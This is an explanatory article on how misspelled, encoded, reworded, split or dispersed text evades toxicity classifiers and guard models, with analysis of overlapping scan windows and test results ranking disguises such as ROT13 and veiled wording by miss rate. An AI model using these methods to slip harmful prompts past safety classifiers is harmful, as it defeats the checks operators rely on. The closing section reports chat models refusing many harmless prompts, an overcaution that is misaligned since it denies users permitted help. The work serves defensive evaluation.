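# How disguised, reworded and split text gets past toxicity classifiers

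## What a toxicity classifier reads and what counts as evading it

A toxicity classifier is a model that scores how likely a text is to be abusive, hateful or threatening. News sites, forums and gaming platforms use these models to sort comments. Companies that run chatbots use a similar model, the input safety classifier, to screen what a user types before a language model answers. Some input safety classifiers are guard models, which are language models fine-tuned (trained further on labelled examples) for this task. All of these systems miss some harmful text, and people can make them miss more by misspelling, encoding, rewording or splitting it.

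The best-known toxicity classifier is Perspective API, a free scoring service from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" one that is likely to drive someone out of a discussion. This broad definition covers mild rudeness as well as threats, so a mildly rude sentence is enough to show how the classifier works.

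### From a sentence to a verdict

*WLV-RIT at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021) reprints the comment "You're just silly." from a public dataset of toxic posts. A classifier's software first splits the comment into tokens, the units (often words or parts of words) that the model works with. A common tokenizer produces six: *You*, the apostrophe, *re*, *just*, *silly* and the full stop. It would split a rarer word into several fragments, because it has a fixed vocabulary and builds everything else from smaller pieces. Each token then becomes a list of numbers that the model learned in training, so the model has the numbers for *silly* but no direct access to its letters. Perspective's newer model, which Lees, Sorensen and colleagues describe in *A New Generation of Perspective API* (2022), is an exception because it starts from bytes.

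The network's layers then mix these numbers, so that *silly* ends up with different values after "You're just" than in "a silly hat". To turn many tokens into one score, Lees and colleagues put a dummy token in front of every text and compute the score from its final values, which carry information from the whole text.

Guard models get there differently, because they generate words. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, describe the usual method. The model gives every possible next word a raw value *z*. The software keeps only the values for two label words, say "safe" and "unsafe", and rescales them so that they add up to 1:

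p(unsafe) = e^z(unsafe) / (e^z(safe) + e^z(unsafe))

With raw values of 3 for "unsafe" and 1 for "safe", the score is about 0.88.

Perspective's documentation, as quoted by a user in a GitHub thread about the rival classifier Detoxify, describes the score as the likelihood that a reader would perceive the comment as toxic. A higher score therefore doesn't necessarily mean a more severe comment. In Google Cloud's example of this difference, "The robot punched me" might get a higher score than "The robot slashed me up", although the second sentence describes worse violence.

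A score of 0.9 doesn't necessarily mean that the classifier is right nine times in ten. Liu and colleagues checked this for nine guard models on twelve datasets. They grouped predictions by confidence, compared the average confidence in each group with the share of correct predictions, and averaged the gaps. For user prompts, the best model had an average gap of 14.4 percentage points, and Liu and colleagues consider anything above 10 poor. Several models gave most of their predictions a confidence above 90%. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are out of date, but it is still a bad idea to treat a raw score as a probability.

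The system flags any text whose toxicity score is above a set threshold. The Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*, a help page for the commenting software Talk, gives 0.8 as the default. If "You're just silly" scored 0.62, Talk would post it by default, but a site with a threshold of 0.5 would flag it.

Lowering the threshold makes the classifier miss fewer toxic comments but flag more harmless ones. Suppose a forum has 1,000 comments, of which 100 are toxic and 900 are harmless. At a threshold of 0.8, the classifier misses 30 of the toxic comments, a false negative rate of 30%, and flags 18 of the harmless ones, a false positive rate of 2%. If the moderators lower the threshold to 0.5, the classifier flags 88 toxic comments and 90 harmless ones. The false negative rate falls to 12% and the false positive rate rises to 10%, but just over half of the 178 flagged comments are now harmless.

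Disguise raises the false negative rate by pushing the scores of toxic comments below the classifier's threshold. A comment that scores 0.85 in plain spelling needs far less disguise than one that scores 0.99. An evasion rate is therefore hard to interpret without its threshold. Hartmann and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, found that papers turned Perspective scores into labels at ad hoc thresholds such as 0.7 and often didn't report the threshold.

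### One verdict per stretch of text

Most of these systems do sequence-level detection, which means they give one verdict for a whole stretch of text without using anything outside it. The alternative is to mark the individual words that make a text toxic. In "You're just silly", the dataset's annotators marked characters 12 to 16 (counting from zero), the word *silly*. Google's interface specification for Perspective allows both, with a summary score for the whole comment and optional scores for parts of it, each with a start and an end.

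*Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection* (2023) compares three ways of marking toxic words. The first uses a word list that scores each word by the fraction of its occurrences that fall inside passages marked as toxic. If *silly* appeared 40 times in the training data, 30 of them inside marked passages, it would score 0.75. The second takes a classifier trained on whole texts and finds the words that contributed most to its output. The third trains a model to label each token directly.

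Marking words shows a moderator which parts of a comment are toxic, but some toxic comments have no such word. In the dataset with the silly comment, 485 of the 7,939 training posts (about 6%) contain no marked passage, although people had judged them toxic, because the insult was in the sentence as a whole. A sequence-level classifier can in principle catch these posts if the text it reads includes the whole sentence.

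Many classifiers read only a few hundred tokens at a time, mainly because longer texts take much more computation. In a transformer, the standard network design for this work, each layer compares every token with every other token. A text of 512 tokens requires 262,144 comparisons per layer, and doubling the length quadruples that number. Designers also fix a maximum length before training. BERT, the 2018 language model underneath many classifiers, accepts at most 512 tokens. A public service must also respond quickly because people are waiting for the answer. Lees and colleagues kept their model small for speed and pretrained it on sequences of at most 512 bytes, which is fewer than a hundred words of English. Guard models built on large language models can usually read much longer texts, but they use more computation per text.

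Most comments fit into a few hundred tokens. How longer comments are scored depends heavily on the software around the model. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters, so any later text had no effect on the score. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, the documentation for a BERT-based input safety classifier, gives a limit of 512 tokens and advises developers to split longer prompts into segments and scan each one. The classifier then gives a separate verdict for each segment, which serves as a window, the stretch of tokens that a classifier reads at one time.

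### The second reader

Somebody or something reads the text after the classifier has passed it, and who that is changes what a disguise has to achieve.

In comment moderation, the classifier often doesn't make the final decision. In Talk, a commenter whose text scores above the threshold gets a warning and a chance to rewrite it. If the new version still scores too high, it goes to a human moderator. The New York Times used Perspective to decide which comments its moderators should look at first, according to Jigsaw (2021). A comment that evades the classifier in such a system avoids the moderators' queue and reaches other readers. They read past a typo without noticing it, but few of them will decode a cipher.

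In prompt screening, the text goes from the classifier to a language model. Llama Prompt Guard 2, for example, labels a whole input "benign" or "malicious" before the main model receives it, and gives the greeting "Hello, world!" a malicious score of 0.001. The main model may be much larger than the classifier and able to interpret languages and codes that the classifier can't. It also acts on the text it receives. But an operator can check the model's answer as well as the prompt, which gives a second chance to catch a harmful exchange. Liu and colleagues found that under adversarial conditions, the confidence of guard models was generally more reliable for answers than for prompts.

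A text evades a toxicity classifier if the classifier lets it through, the second reader still understands it, and its harmful meaning survives.

People tend to forget that an altered text counts as evasion only if it keeps its meaning. Jigsaw cites a study by the commenting platform OpenWeb in which 44.7% of the commenters who edited their text after a warning replaced or removed offensive words. Changing "You're just silly" to "You're just mistaken" lowers the score but isn't evasion, because the insult is gone, whereas "You're just s1lly" keeps the insult and does count. A count of texts that scored under the threshold would include both, so a test of evasion needs people or another model to check that the altered text still means the same thing.

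None of the conditions includes intent, which may be a weakness. Hartmann and colleagues cite a case in which Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. The Hindi comment meets all three conditions even though its author disguised nothing. The practical solution is to start with texts that the classifier flags in their plain form and count only those that get through after the change.

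### Five ways past the classifier

The conditions help separate five things that often go under one name. Obfuscation changes the characters of a text but leaves the words readable to a person. Encoding rewrites the whole text by a reversible rule, so someone has to decode it. Paraphrase says the same thing in other words. A phrase is cut at a boundary when the software splits it between two windows. Dispersal places parts of the content so far apart that no single window or message contains them all.

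| Kind | Harmless example | Why the classifier may pass it | What the second reader has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscation | "You're just s1lly." | The altered word breaks into different tokens | Read past the digit |
| Encoding | "Zpv'sf kvtu tjmmz." (each letter moved on by one) | Hardly any familiar word is left | Find the rule and reverse it |
| Paraphrase | "You and good sense have yet to meet." | Every word is polite | Draw the inference |
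| Phrase cut at a boundary | One window ends with "You have the manners of"; the next begins with "a garden gnome" | Each window holds half an insult | Nothing, since the text is intact |
| Dispersal | "You have the manners of" in Monday's message, "a garden gnome" in Friday's | No window or message holds both halves | Remember the parts and join them |

Whether an encoded text counts as an evasion depends almost entirely on the setting, because an insult fails if its audience can't read it. Almost nobody would understand "Zpv'sf kvtu tjmmz" ("You're just silly" with each letter moved forward by one) under a news article, but a language model may be able to decode it. People can read obfuscated text, and language models often can too. Paraphrases are uncertain in a different way, since a polite enough rewording is no longer an insult, and reasonable people will disagree about how polite it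 has to be.

Unlike the other four cases, a phrase can be cut at a window boundary by accident, in any long text, without anyone altering it. The words are still next to each other in the input, so a window that started slightly earlier or later would contain the whole phrase, which is why overlapping windows solve this problem. Moving the window doesn't help in the other four cases, because it either already contains the disguised words or is too short to cover both parts of the message.

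### Perspective API and its closure

Much of the older evidence comes from Perspective, a service Jigsaw launched in 2017. Jigsaw reported that it was handling 500 million requests a day by February 2021. It covers eighteen languages and, besides toxicity, scores narrower attributes such as insult, profanity and threat. Researchers adopted it as a standard tool. Hartmann and colleagues surveyed 241 papers that use or study it, and they describe a circular practice in which Perspective was used to label training data, filter the text that language models learned from, and then evaluate the resulting models.

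The service ends on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes this to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind. Jigsaw offers no direct help with migration.

Older results were hard to compare even before the announcement, because Jigsaw retrained the model without telling its users. Hartmann and colleagues report that rescoring older texts with a later version cut the number of toxic labels by a net 49% and changed the ranking of language models in HELM, a widely used benchmark suite. Two papers that both write "Perspective, threshold 0.7" may have used quite different versions of the model. Tests of disguised text have the same problem. When researchers tried misspelled insults on Perspective in 2017, they were testing a model that Jigsaw has long since replaced.

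After the closure, nobody outside Google will be able to settle such doubts by rerunning the texts. To limit the damage, Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets, which give later classifiers a fixed baseline for those texts. The archive only partly meets the needs of research on evasion, because it can't supply scores for disguises that nobody submitted before the closure.

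The obvious replacements for Perspective also have problems. Detoxify is open and anyone can keep a copy, but its training data come from Jigsaw's competitions and it covers only seven languages. OpenAI's moderation service uses a model name that always points to the latest version, so the model can change unannounced, as Perspective did. For new projects, Hartmann and colleagues recommend open-weight classifiers with a clear version number, and human labels where possible. For the published results on Perspective, readers can only note the date of each test and be wary of comparing percentages across years.

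## Why overlapping windows catch only phrases cut at a boundary

Suppose someone posts a 10,000-token essay on a forum whose classifier can process 510 tokens at a time. If the software scored only the opening, it would miss an insult further down. A common solution is to divide the essay into windows, score each one separately, and flag the whole essay if the highest score is above the threshold.

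*SusFactor*, the documentation for a prompt classifier from 0DIN, describes a typical setup. The underlying model accepts 512 tokens, two of which mark the start and end of the text, leaving 510 for the text itself. The software converts the whole input to tokens and starts a new window every 460 tokens, so neighbouring windows share 50. The classifier scores each window separately and flags the input if any window scores 0.5 or more.

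Keeping the highest score makes sense because one threat is enough to make a long text threatening. If one window out of 22 scores 0.95 and the rest score 0.02, the average is 0.06, so averaging would let the threat pass. *Toxicity Begets Toxicity* (2025), a study of political podcasts, uses the highest score for one-minute stretches of speech, and *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) uses it for comments by peer reviewers.

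A long document's score is also inaccurate for shorter samples taken from it. *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023) reaches this conclusion by comparing Perspective's scores for whole documents with the average scores of their chunks. Perspective's limit of 501 characters may partly explain the inaccuracy.

### How long a phrase the overlap protects

Windows placed end to end would already cover every token of the essay, but the edge between two windows can fall in the middle of a phrase. For example, the insult "Your singing reminds the entire village of a rusted garden gate opening" is 12 tokens long if each word counts as one. If one window ends after "village" and the next begins with "of", the first contains a remark about someone's singing and the second contains a remark about a gate, neither of which is insulting.

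Overlap solves this problem by starting each window before the previous one ends. In 0DIN's setup, the first window covers tokens 0 to 509 and the second covers tokens 460 to 969. If the insult starts at token 505, the first window ends in the middle of it, but the second window contains all of it.

This works for any phrase up to a certain length, which depends on the window length W, the overlap O and the stride S = W − O. Windows start at tokens 0, S, 2S and so on. For a phrase of L tokens, find the last window that starts at or before the phrase, and let r be the number of tokens from the start of that window to the start of the phrase. The phrase lies whole in this window if

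r + L ≤ W

If it doesn't, no other window contains the whole phrase either, because earlier windows end sooner and later windows start after the phrase has begun. The worst case is a phrase that starts one token before the next window, where r = S − 1. Putting this value into the condition gives

L ≤ W − S + 1 = O + 1

A phrase is certain to fit entirely within at least one window, wherever it starts, if and only if it has at most O + 1 tokens, where O is the number of tokens by which consecutive windows overlap. With an overlap of 50, the limit is 51 tokens.

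A longer phrase may still be lucky. If it fits in a window at all, an edge cuts it only when r is greater than W − L. That is true for L − 1 − O of the S possible values of r. If all starting positions are equally likely, the share of positions at which no window contains the whole phrase is therefore

(L − 1 − O) / S

Without overlap, a window edge would split the 12-token insult at 11 of 510 positions, or 2.2%. With 0DIN's overlap of 50 tokens, at least one window always contains the whole insult. But for a 120-token passage, about a paragraph, the overlap lowers the chance of a split only from 23% to 15%. A short overlap therefore works well for a one-line insult, but not for an argument that takes a whole paragraph to become insulting.

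The classifier may also flag a phrase that has been cut. If the offensive part is a single word, one of the two windows still contains it. The 2.2% is therefore an upper limit on how many more of these insults the classifier could catch because overlap keeps them whole.

Published settings vary a lot. DragonHPC's *dragon.ai.inference.prompt_guard_utils.PromptGuard*, the documentation for a set of tools built around a Meta classifier, describes taking the highest score across chunks but doesn't mention overlap. Meta's advice to developers about long prompts doesn't mention it either. F5's *Prompt Guard*, the documentation for an experimental filter based on Llama, gives a default overlap of half a window, which the operator can turn off. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), the technical report on an open-weight input safety classifier, also uses an overlap of half a window in its examples, but its windows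 are longer.

The last three columns of the table follow from the formulas above, on the assumption that DragonHPC's chunks lie end to end.

| Setting | Window | Overlap | Longest phrase that is always whole | Positions at which an edge cuts a 120-token passage | Windows for 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DragonHPC | 512 | None mentioned | 1 | 23% | 20 |
| *SusFactor* | 510 | 50 | 51 | 15% | 22 |
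| *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* | 510 | 254 | 255 | 0% | 39 |
| F5, default | 512 | 256 | 257 | 0% | 39 |
| *HaloGuard 1.0*, shorter window | 1,024 | 512 | 513 | 0% | 19 |
| *HaloGuard 1.0*, longer window | 4,096 | 2,048 | 2,049 | 0% | 4 |

An operator who knows what length of passage matters can choose the overlap directly. Fully protecting a 120-token passage takes an overlap of 119 tokens, which splits the essay into 26 windows of 510 tokens instead of 22. This takes much less computation than overlapping by half. It isn't always possible to check a provider's settings, though. 0DIN also offers its classifier as an online service but doesn't publish that service's window length or stride, and *SusFactor* warns that the two versions can disagree about very long inputs.

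### Why a disguised phrase still gets through

The guarantee is only about where the words lie. To conclude that the software will flag a text, we need two premises:

1. The harmful phrase has at most O + 1 tokens.
2. The classifier gives a score above the threshold to any window that contains the whole phrase.

If some window contains the whole phrase and the classifier scores that window above the threshold, the highest-score rule flags the text. Overlap makes it more likely that a window contains the whole phrase, but it doesn't change which phrases the classifier can recognise.

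Suppose a long comment contains "You're just s1lly", and the classifier doesn't recognise the insult in that spelling. The phrase is short enough to fit whole in at least one window, and it may fit in two. But the software converts the text to tokens before dividing it into windows, so both windows contain the same fragments of "s1lly". A classifier that misses the insult in one window will usually miss it in the next. The same is true of an insult disguised by a cipher or a polite paraphrase, because the second window repeats the same disguised text.

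Spacing can break both premises. The insult about singing has 60 letters. If the writer puts a space after every letter and the tokenizer turns each letter into a separate token, the phrase grows from 12 tokens to 60. This exceeds the limit of 51, so at 9 of 460 positions, or 2.0%, no window contains the whole phrase. A longer overlap would fix that. The bigger problem is that at the other 98% of positions, a window contains the whole phrase but the classifier may not recognise it. DragonHPC handles these problems separately, dividing long texts into chunks and using a different function to remove spaces that break up larger tokens.

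When someone spreads the parts of a message through a text, L is the length from the first part to the last, including the harmless text in between. If L is greater than the window length W, no window can contain the whole message, even if a new window starts at every token. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Prompt Overflow* that checking a text window by window is fragile when each window contains little evidence of harm, whether or not the windows overlap.

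*HaloGuard 1.0* overstates what overlap does. It credits overlap with removing the unmonitored gaps that arise when software reads only part of a text, but windows placed end to end remove those gaps too. It also claims that the method catches harmful requests spread so thinly that each region of the text looks safe. But the software flags a text only if at least one window looks unsafe, so the claim can hold only for requests that are less thinly spread.

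### Whether a second score helps

The word "only" in this section's heading is slightly too strong. A phrase near an edge can appear whole in two overlapping windows, with different text around it in each. The classifier scores both windows, and one score may be above the threshold when the other isn't.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2019), in *Fast and Accurate Capitalization and Punctuation for Automatic Speech Recognition*, showed that surrounding text can matter a lot in a different task, adding punctuation and capital letters to speech transcripts. Their software made many mistakes near the edges of its windows, where words had little context on one side, so they overlapped the windows by half. Where two predictions competed, they kept the one from the window with more context.

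The F1 score combines the share of predictions that are correct with the share of real cases that the model finds. With a transformer model, F1 rose from 0.56 to 0.71 for question marks and from 0.81 to 0.87 for capital letters. These gains can't come from repairing cut words, because the software never divided a word between windows. An older type of network gained only one or two points from the same change, so the size of the benefit depends on the model.

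It's unclear how much of this applies to toxicity. Nguyen and colleagues could discard the predictions they trusted least, whereas the highest-score rule keeps whichever score is higher. A toxicity classifier also needs much less context to recognise a plain insult than a punctuation model does to recognise a question.

We can put a limit on the effect. A phrase no longer than the overlap lies whole in two windows at O − L + 1 of the S starting positions. For a 12-token phrase in 0DIN's setup, that is 39 of 460 positions, or 8.5%. Suppose the classifier recognises a disguised version of the phrase in 20% of the windows that contain it. If the two windows' scores were independent, two tries would catch it 36% of the time. But only 8.5% of positions allow two tries, so the overall rate would rise from 20% to just over 21%.

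Overlapping by half makes the second score much more common. In the peer review study's setup, a 12-token phrase lies whole in two windows at 95% of positions, and the same calculation gives 35%, which would be a real improvement. The argument against overlap as a defence therefore depends quite heavily on the two scores being correlated. They almost certainly are, because both windows contain the same disguise and much of the same surrounding text. The strength of the correlation is an open question, and it probably differs between a misspelling that the classifier nearly recognises and a cipher that it can't read at all.

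### The cost in false alarms

Every additional window is another chance to flag a harmless text. Suppose the classifier flags 0.5% of harmless windows by mistake. If the errors are independent, the share of harmless texts with at least one mistaken flag among n windows is

1 − (1 − 0.005)^n

A comment that fits in one window has a 0.5% chance of a false alarm. For the 10,000-token essay, the chance is 9.5% with 20 windows and no overlap, and 10.4% with the 22 windows in 0DIN's setup. Most of the increase comes from dividing the text and keeping the highest score, since the short overlap adds only 0.9 percentage points. Overlapping by half takes 39 windows and raises the chance to 18%.

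These figures are too high because they assume that the windows' errors are independent. Neighbouring windows share tokens, and even distant windows share an author and a topic. If the classifier mistakes a surgeon's vocabulary for violence in one part of an essay, it will probably do so again in another, so the false flags are concentrated in fewer texts. If all the windows of a text were right or wrong together, the false positive rate would stay at 0.5%. With 22 windows, the real rate is probably between 0.5% and 10%, and an operator would have to measure it on whole harmless texts of that length.

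Correlation between windows also limits what a test on them can show. *When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests* (Shi, Zhang and Shi, 2026) studied classifiers for time series, such as recordings from motion sensors. It simulated windows with a 75% overlap and applied a statistical test that treats each window as independent. In 16.9% of cases, the test reported a difference that didn't exist, compared with 7.2% for a method that allows for dependence. A safety team that scores thousands of overlapping windows from a few hundred essays could likewise be too confident in its error rates if it treats the windows as independent.

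A higher threshold for long texts would reduce false alarms. To bring the essay's false positive rate back to 0.5%, the classifier could flag only about 0.02% of harmless windows, again assuming independent errors. At that threshold, it would also miss more of the lightly disguised text.

Overlapping windows also require more computation, because the classifier reads each token of a long text W/S times on average. That is about 1.1 times in 0DIN's setup and twice when windows overlap by half. *Chunking Strategies for Multimodal AI Systems* (Shashanka, Charan and Banu, 2025) describes the same trade-off for search systems, where overlap keeps more context but takes more storage and computation. Because of the extra time, HaloGuard's developers intend overlapping windows mainly for background monitoring, and the check that runs before the language model answers reads a single window.

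### Dilution and window length

A plainly spelled phrase can get a low score even when it fits whole in one window, if a lot of harmless text surrounds it. This is called dilution. 0DIN's classifier is a simple example because it averages the values of all the tokens in a window before computing the score. A 12-token insult contributes about 2% of the values in a 510-token window, but 19% in a 64-token window. The effect on the score isn't exactly proportional to these shares, because the network's layers mix information between tokens before the averaging.

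In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) measured dilution in 15 guard models. They put passages with known labels into harmless Wikipedia text, with total lengths from 256 to about 32,000 words. As the text got longer, the average share of harmful passages the models caught fell from 76% to 25%. Their accuracy on harmless passages hardly changed, so most of them weren't simply becoming erratic.

Longer texts might be harder to classify for reasons other than dilution, so Chen and colleagues also ran a control in which copies of the harmful passage filled the whole text. The text grew just as long, but the proportion of harmful content didn't fall. The share that the models caught still dropped from 85% to 68%, so length has some effect of its own, but dilution accounts for most of the loss.

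They also examined the internal workings of six of the models. A transformer gives each token a weight, called attention, when it combines information to classify a text. From the shortest texts to the longest, attention on the harmful passage fell to between a fifth and a third of its original level. The gap between the raw values for "unsafe" and "safe" also shrank. If dilution changed the raw values in the earlier example from 3 and 1 to 1.5 and 2, the score would fall from 0.88 to 0.38, and a threshold of 0.5 would let the text through.

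These figures come from guard models that read thousands of words at once, so they don't measure dilution within 510 tokens. But they suggest that shorter windows could help, because a harmful phrase takes up more of a short window. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues gave the models only the harmful passage, and the share the models caught rose from 48% to 70%. With an equal amount of the surrounding text instead, it fell to 24%. Cutting a text into chunks, with settings that depend on its length, improved the average result of six guard models by 22% across five benchmarks.

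Window length is a separate choice from overlap. With 128-token windows and the overlap still at 50, the longest phrase guaranteed to appear whole in at least one window is still 51 tokens, because that limit depends only on the overlap. The 12-token insult now makes up 9% of its window instead of 2%, so the surrounding text should dilute it less. But the stride is only 78 tokens, so the 10,000-token essay needs 128 windows. At 0.5% false positives per window and with independent errors, the software would flag 47% of harmless essays of that length.

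Short windows also remove context that the classifier may need. "I'm going to kill you" is harmless in a conversation about a chess game, but a short window might not include the part about chess. A long window doesn't help if the classifier can't handle it. The HaloGuard models trained on inputs of at most 1,200 tokens, yet one example in *HaloGuard 1.0* uses windows of 4,096 tokens. Their accuracy on short prompts may not hold for windows of that size.

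### Experiments on overlap

Overlap is most clearly useful when a model misses every phrase that is cut. In *Multilingual Language Processing From Bytes*, Gillick, Brunk and colleagues (2015) trained a model to find the names of people, places and organisations in 60-byte segments. In training, they ignored any name that didn't fit inside a segment, so the model learned to ignore incomplete names. If the segments were placed end to end, it would miss every name that crossed an edge.

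"Jean-Jacques Rousseau" takes up 21 bytes, so a window edge would cut it at 20 of 60 positions, or a third of the time. Gillick and colleagues overlapped their windows by 30 bytes, which keeps any name of up to 31 bytes whole in at least one window. Overlap helps much less in toxicity detection, where edges rarely cut a short insult because it is tiny compared with the window.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, compared chunks with and without overlap directly. They gave a Llama model with 70 billion parameters four tasks on texts of about 128,000 tokens. The model worked on each chunk separately and then combined its partial answers. Adding an overlap of 1,000 tokens gave these scores, where higher is better:

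| Task | 16,000-token chunks, no overlap | With overlap | 4,000-token chunks, no overlap | With overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up a stored value | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Answering questions | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Summarising | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Identifying a hidden speaker | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Overlap made no consistent difference, and the largest change was a drop in performance. The experiment is only indirect evidence, because none of its tasks is toxicity detection and a model combined the answers instead of keeping the highest score. Still, some of the results roughly match what the derivation predicts. A stored value is so short that window edges almost never cut it, so overlap had little to improve. Identifying a speaker requires clues from all over a script, and an overlap of 1,000 tokens can't bring them together. The drop in question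 answering is harder to explain. Xu and colleagues suggest that large overlaps could give the model repeated or conflicting information when it combines the answers.

*C-HAT-Bench* (2026) tests a wider range of overlaps, but on detectors of AI-written Chinese text. It uses 973 news texts generated by a GPT model and the 973 human-written originals. The windows are 512 tokens long and overlap by 0% to 95%, in steps of five percentage points. For each overlap, the study measures how reliably a detector ranks AI-written texts above human ones. Three of the detectors did best on average with an overlap of half a window, and three others with about a fifth. Slightly larger or smaller overlaps gave very similar results.

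This test is closer to a safety classifier in that each text gets a single score. But *C-HAT-Bench* averages the window scores, and signs of AI writing can appear throughout a text, so a window edge that cuts one sentence removes very little of the evidence. An insult may be in only one sentence of a long essay. Cutting that sentence could matter more, and averaging the scores would hide the insult.

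No published experiment seems to have run the same safety classifier on the same harmful texts with and without overlap. The developers of these classifiers explain in their documentation why they use overlap, but they rely on reasoning like the derivation above. F5, for example, advises operators to measure how the window settings affect speed on their own hardware and data, but does not compare how many attacks the filter catches under different settings.

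A direct test would be fairly easy to design. The tester would place plain and disguised insults of different lengths at every position relative to the window edges, then count the misses with and without overlap. An ordinary benchmark wouldn't be enough, because most comments fit in one window, where overlap changes nothing. Even in long texts, the expected gain for a plain 12-token insult is at most 2.2 percentage points, apart from any effect of scoring some of the text twice. The disguised insults would be more interesting than the plain ones, because they would show how often a second window catches what the first one missed.

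## How the kinds of disguise compare in tests of safety classifiers

Researchers have tested disguises far more than overlap. The broadest comparison is *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, by Bassani and Sanchez (2025) of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They gave 15 models the same prompts in several disguises. Thirteen were guard models, and the other two were the same general-purpose Mistral model with two different sets of instructions.

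Bassani and Sanchez started with 100 unsafe prompts from SimpleSafetyTests, a public set of plainly dangerous requests, and changed them in four ways. The examples here use the harmless question "How do I tease my brother?" instead of the original prompts. The first method added typos to each keyword ("taese"). Camouflage also altered only the keywords, for example by spacing out the letters ("t e a s e") or swapping some for similar-looking characters ("t3as3"). Ciphers rewrote the whole prompt. The ROT13 cipher, for example, moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet and gives "Ubj qb V grnfr zl oebgure?" Veiled wording replaced the request with a hint, such as "How might I brighten my brother's day in a way he won't enjoy?" They wrote the veiled versions by hand because automatic rewriting often changed the meaning.

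The table gives false negative rates, the share of unsafe prompts that got through. The paper lists a rate for each model, and each average here is the simple mean of those 15 rates.

| Change to the prompt | Average of 15 models | Llama Guard 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 1% |
| Similar-looking characters in the keywords | 13% | 10% |
| Spaces between the letters of the keywords | 16% | 3% |
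| Neighbouring letters swapped in each keyword | 20% | 9% |
| Veiled wording | 30% | 32% |
| ROT13 cipher | 75% | 74% |

The ciphers changed every word while the typos and camouflage changed only the keywords, so some of ROT13's lead may come from the amount of text it alters. Results also differed between ciphers, averaging 82% for Morse code and 52% for a version that replaced each letter with its numerical character code.

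Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B has its own column because it accounted for 56% of guard model downloads from Hugging Face in February 2025. Its rise from 1% to 3% on spaced letters is a difference of two prompts out of 100, which could easily be chance. Its rise to 32% on veiled wording is too large to be chance, since the 95% confidence interval for that figure is about 24% to 42%.

Results varied widely between the 15 models, especially for spacing, which raised the miss rate by nine percentage points on average. Two of IBM's Granite Guardian models missed none of the spaced prompts. With one set of instructions, the Mistral model missed 40% of them, although it had missed only 2% of the same prompts in plain spelling. Llama Guard 3 8B missed 3% of the spaced prompts, while the smaller Llama Guard 3 1B missed 26%. Google's ShieldGemma 9B missed 27%, but it had already missed 28% of the plain prompts,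 so spacing did not raise its miss rate. For this reason, the rise in a model's miss rate is usually more informative than its miss rate on spaced prompts alone.

### Recognising harm or distrusting odd text

A classifier that flagged everything would have a false negative rate of zero. To detect this, Bassani and Sanchez also disguised 100 safe prompts, using all the same methods except veiled wording.

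The Granite Guardian models' low miss rates on camouflaged text came with many false alarms. When the keywords contained similar-looking characters, the four models missed at most 1% of the unsafe prompts but also flagged 92% to 99% of the safe controls. They had apparently learned to treat such text as suspicious regardless of its meaning.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, propose a simple measure for this, the harm gap. They tested chat models and counted refusals, but the same subtraction works for a classifier's flags:

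harm gap = share of harmful prompts flagged − share of harmless prompts flagged

A perfect classifier has a gap of 100 percentage points, and a classifier that ignores what the text says has a gap of about zero. Applying the formula to some of the Joint Research Centre's results gives this:

| Model | Disguise | Unsafe prompts flagged | Safe prompts flagged | Harm gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3 8B | Similar-looking characters | 100% | 92% | 8 |
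| Granite Guardian 3 8B | Spaced letters | 100% | 1% | 99 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Similar-looking characters | 90% | 21% | 69 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Spaced letters | 97% | 0% | 97 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | ROT13 | 26% | 3% | 23 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Numerical character codes | 29% | 48% | −19 |

The Granite Guardian models treat text with character substitutions as unsafe regardless of its content, but Bassani and Sanchez go too far in concluding the same about camouflaged text in general. Three of the four models flagged only 0% to 4% of the safe prompts with spaced letters, so they could evidently still tell safe prompts from unsafe ones. The paper's claim that guard models can't understand ciphers is nearly right, though Llama Guard 3 8B may be an exception on ROT13. It flagged 26 unsafe prompts and only 3 safe ones, which is unlikely to be chance. On numerical codes, the same model flagged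 more safe prompts than unsafe ones, so those flags don't help identify unsafe text.

The controls also change the order of the disguises. Character substitutions made it much harder for the models to separate harmful prompts from safe ones than spaced letters did, although their false negative rate was slightly lower (13% compared with 16%). The 15 models flagged an average of 43% of safe prompts with character substitutions, compared with 3% of those with spaced letters. The average harm gap is 92 points for plain text, 81 for spaced letters, 43 for character substitutions and 7 for ROT13.

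Flagging text just because it looks odd is not necessarily bad. Few people have an innocent reason to write to a chatbot in Morse code, and Zhang and colleagues take no position on whether blanket refusal is right. But everybody makes typos, and Granite Guardian 3 2B flagged 62% of safe prompts that had one wrong letter in each keyword. The larger version flagged 27%. False negative rates don't measure this kind of error, so an operator who chose between the models on those rates alone would learn of it only when users complained.

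Zhang and colleagues show that testing only harmful prompts is misleading. They gave four chat models harmful and harmless prompts about the same subjects, all written in look-alike letters. Llama 3.1 8B refused 99% of both kinds, while Qwen2.5 7B refused 91% of the harmful prompts and only 30% of the harmless ones. A test with only the harmful prompts would have made Llama seem a little safer and missed how often it refused harmless ones. Matching the subjects makes this a demanding control, because a model can't pass it by reacting to the topic.

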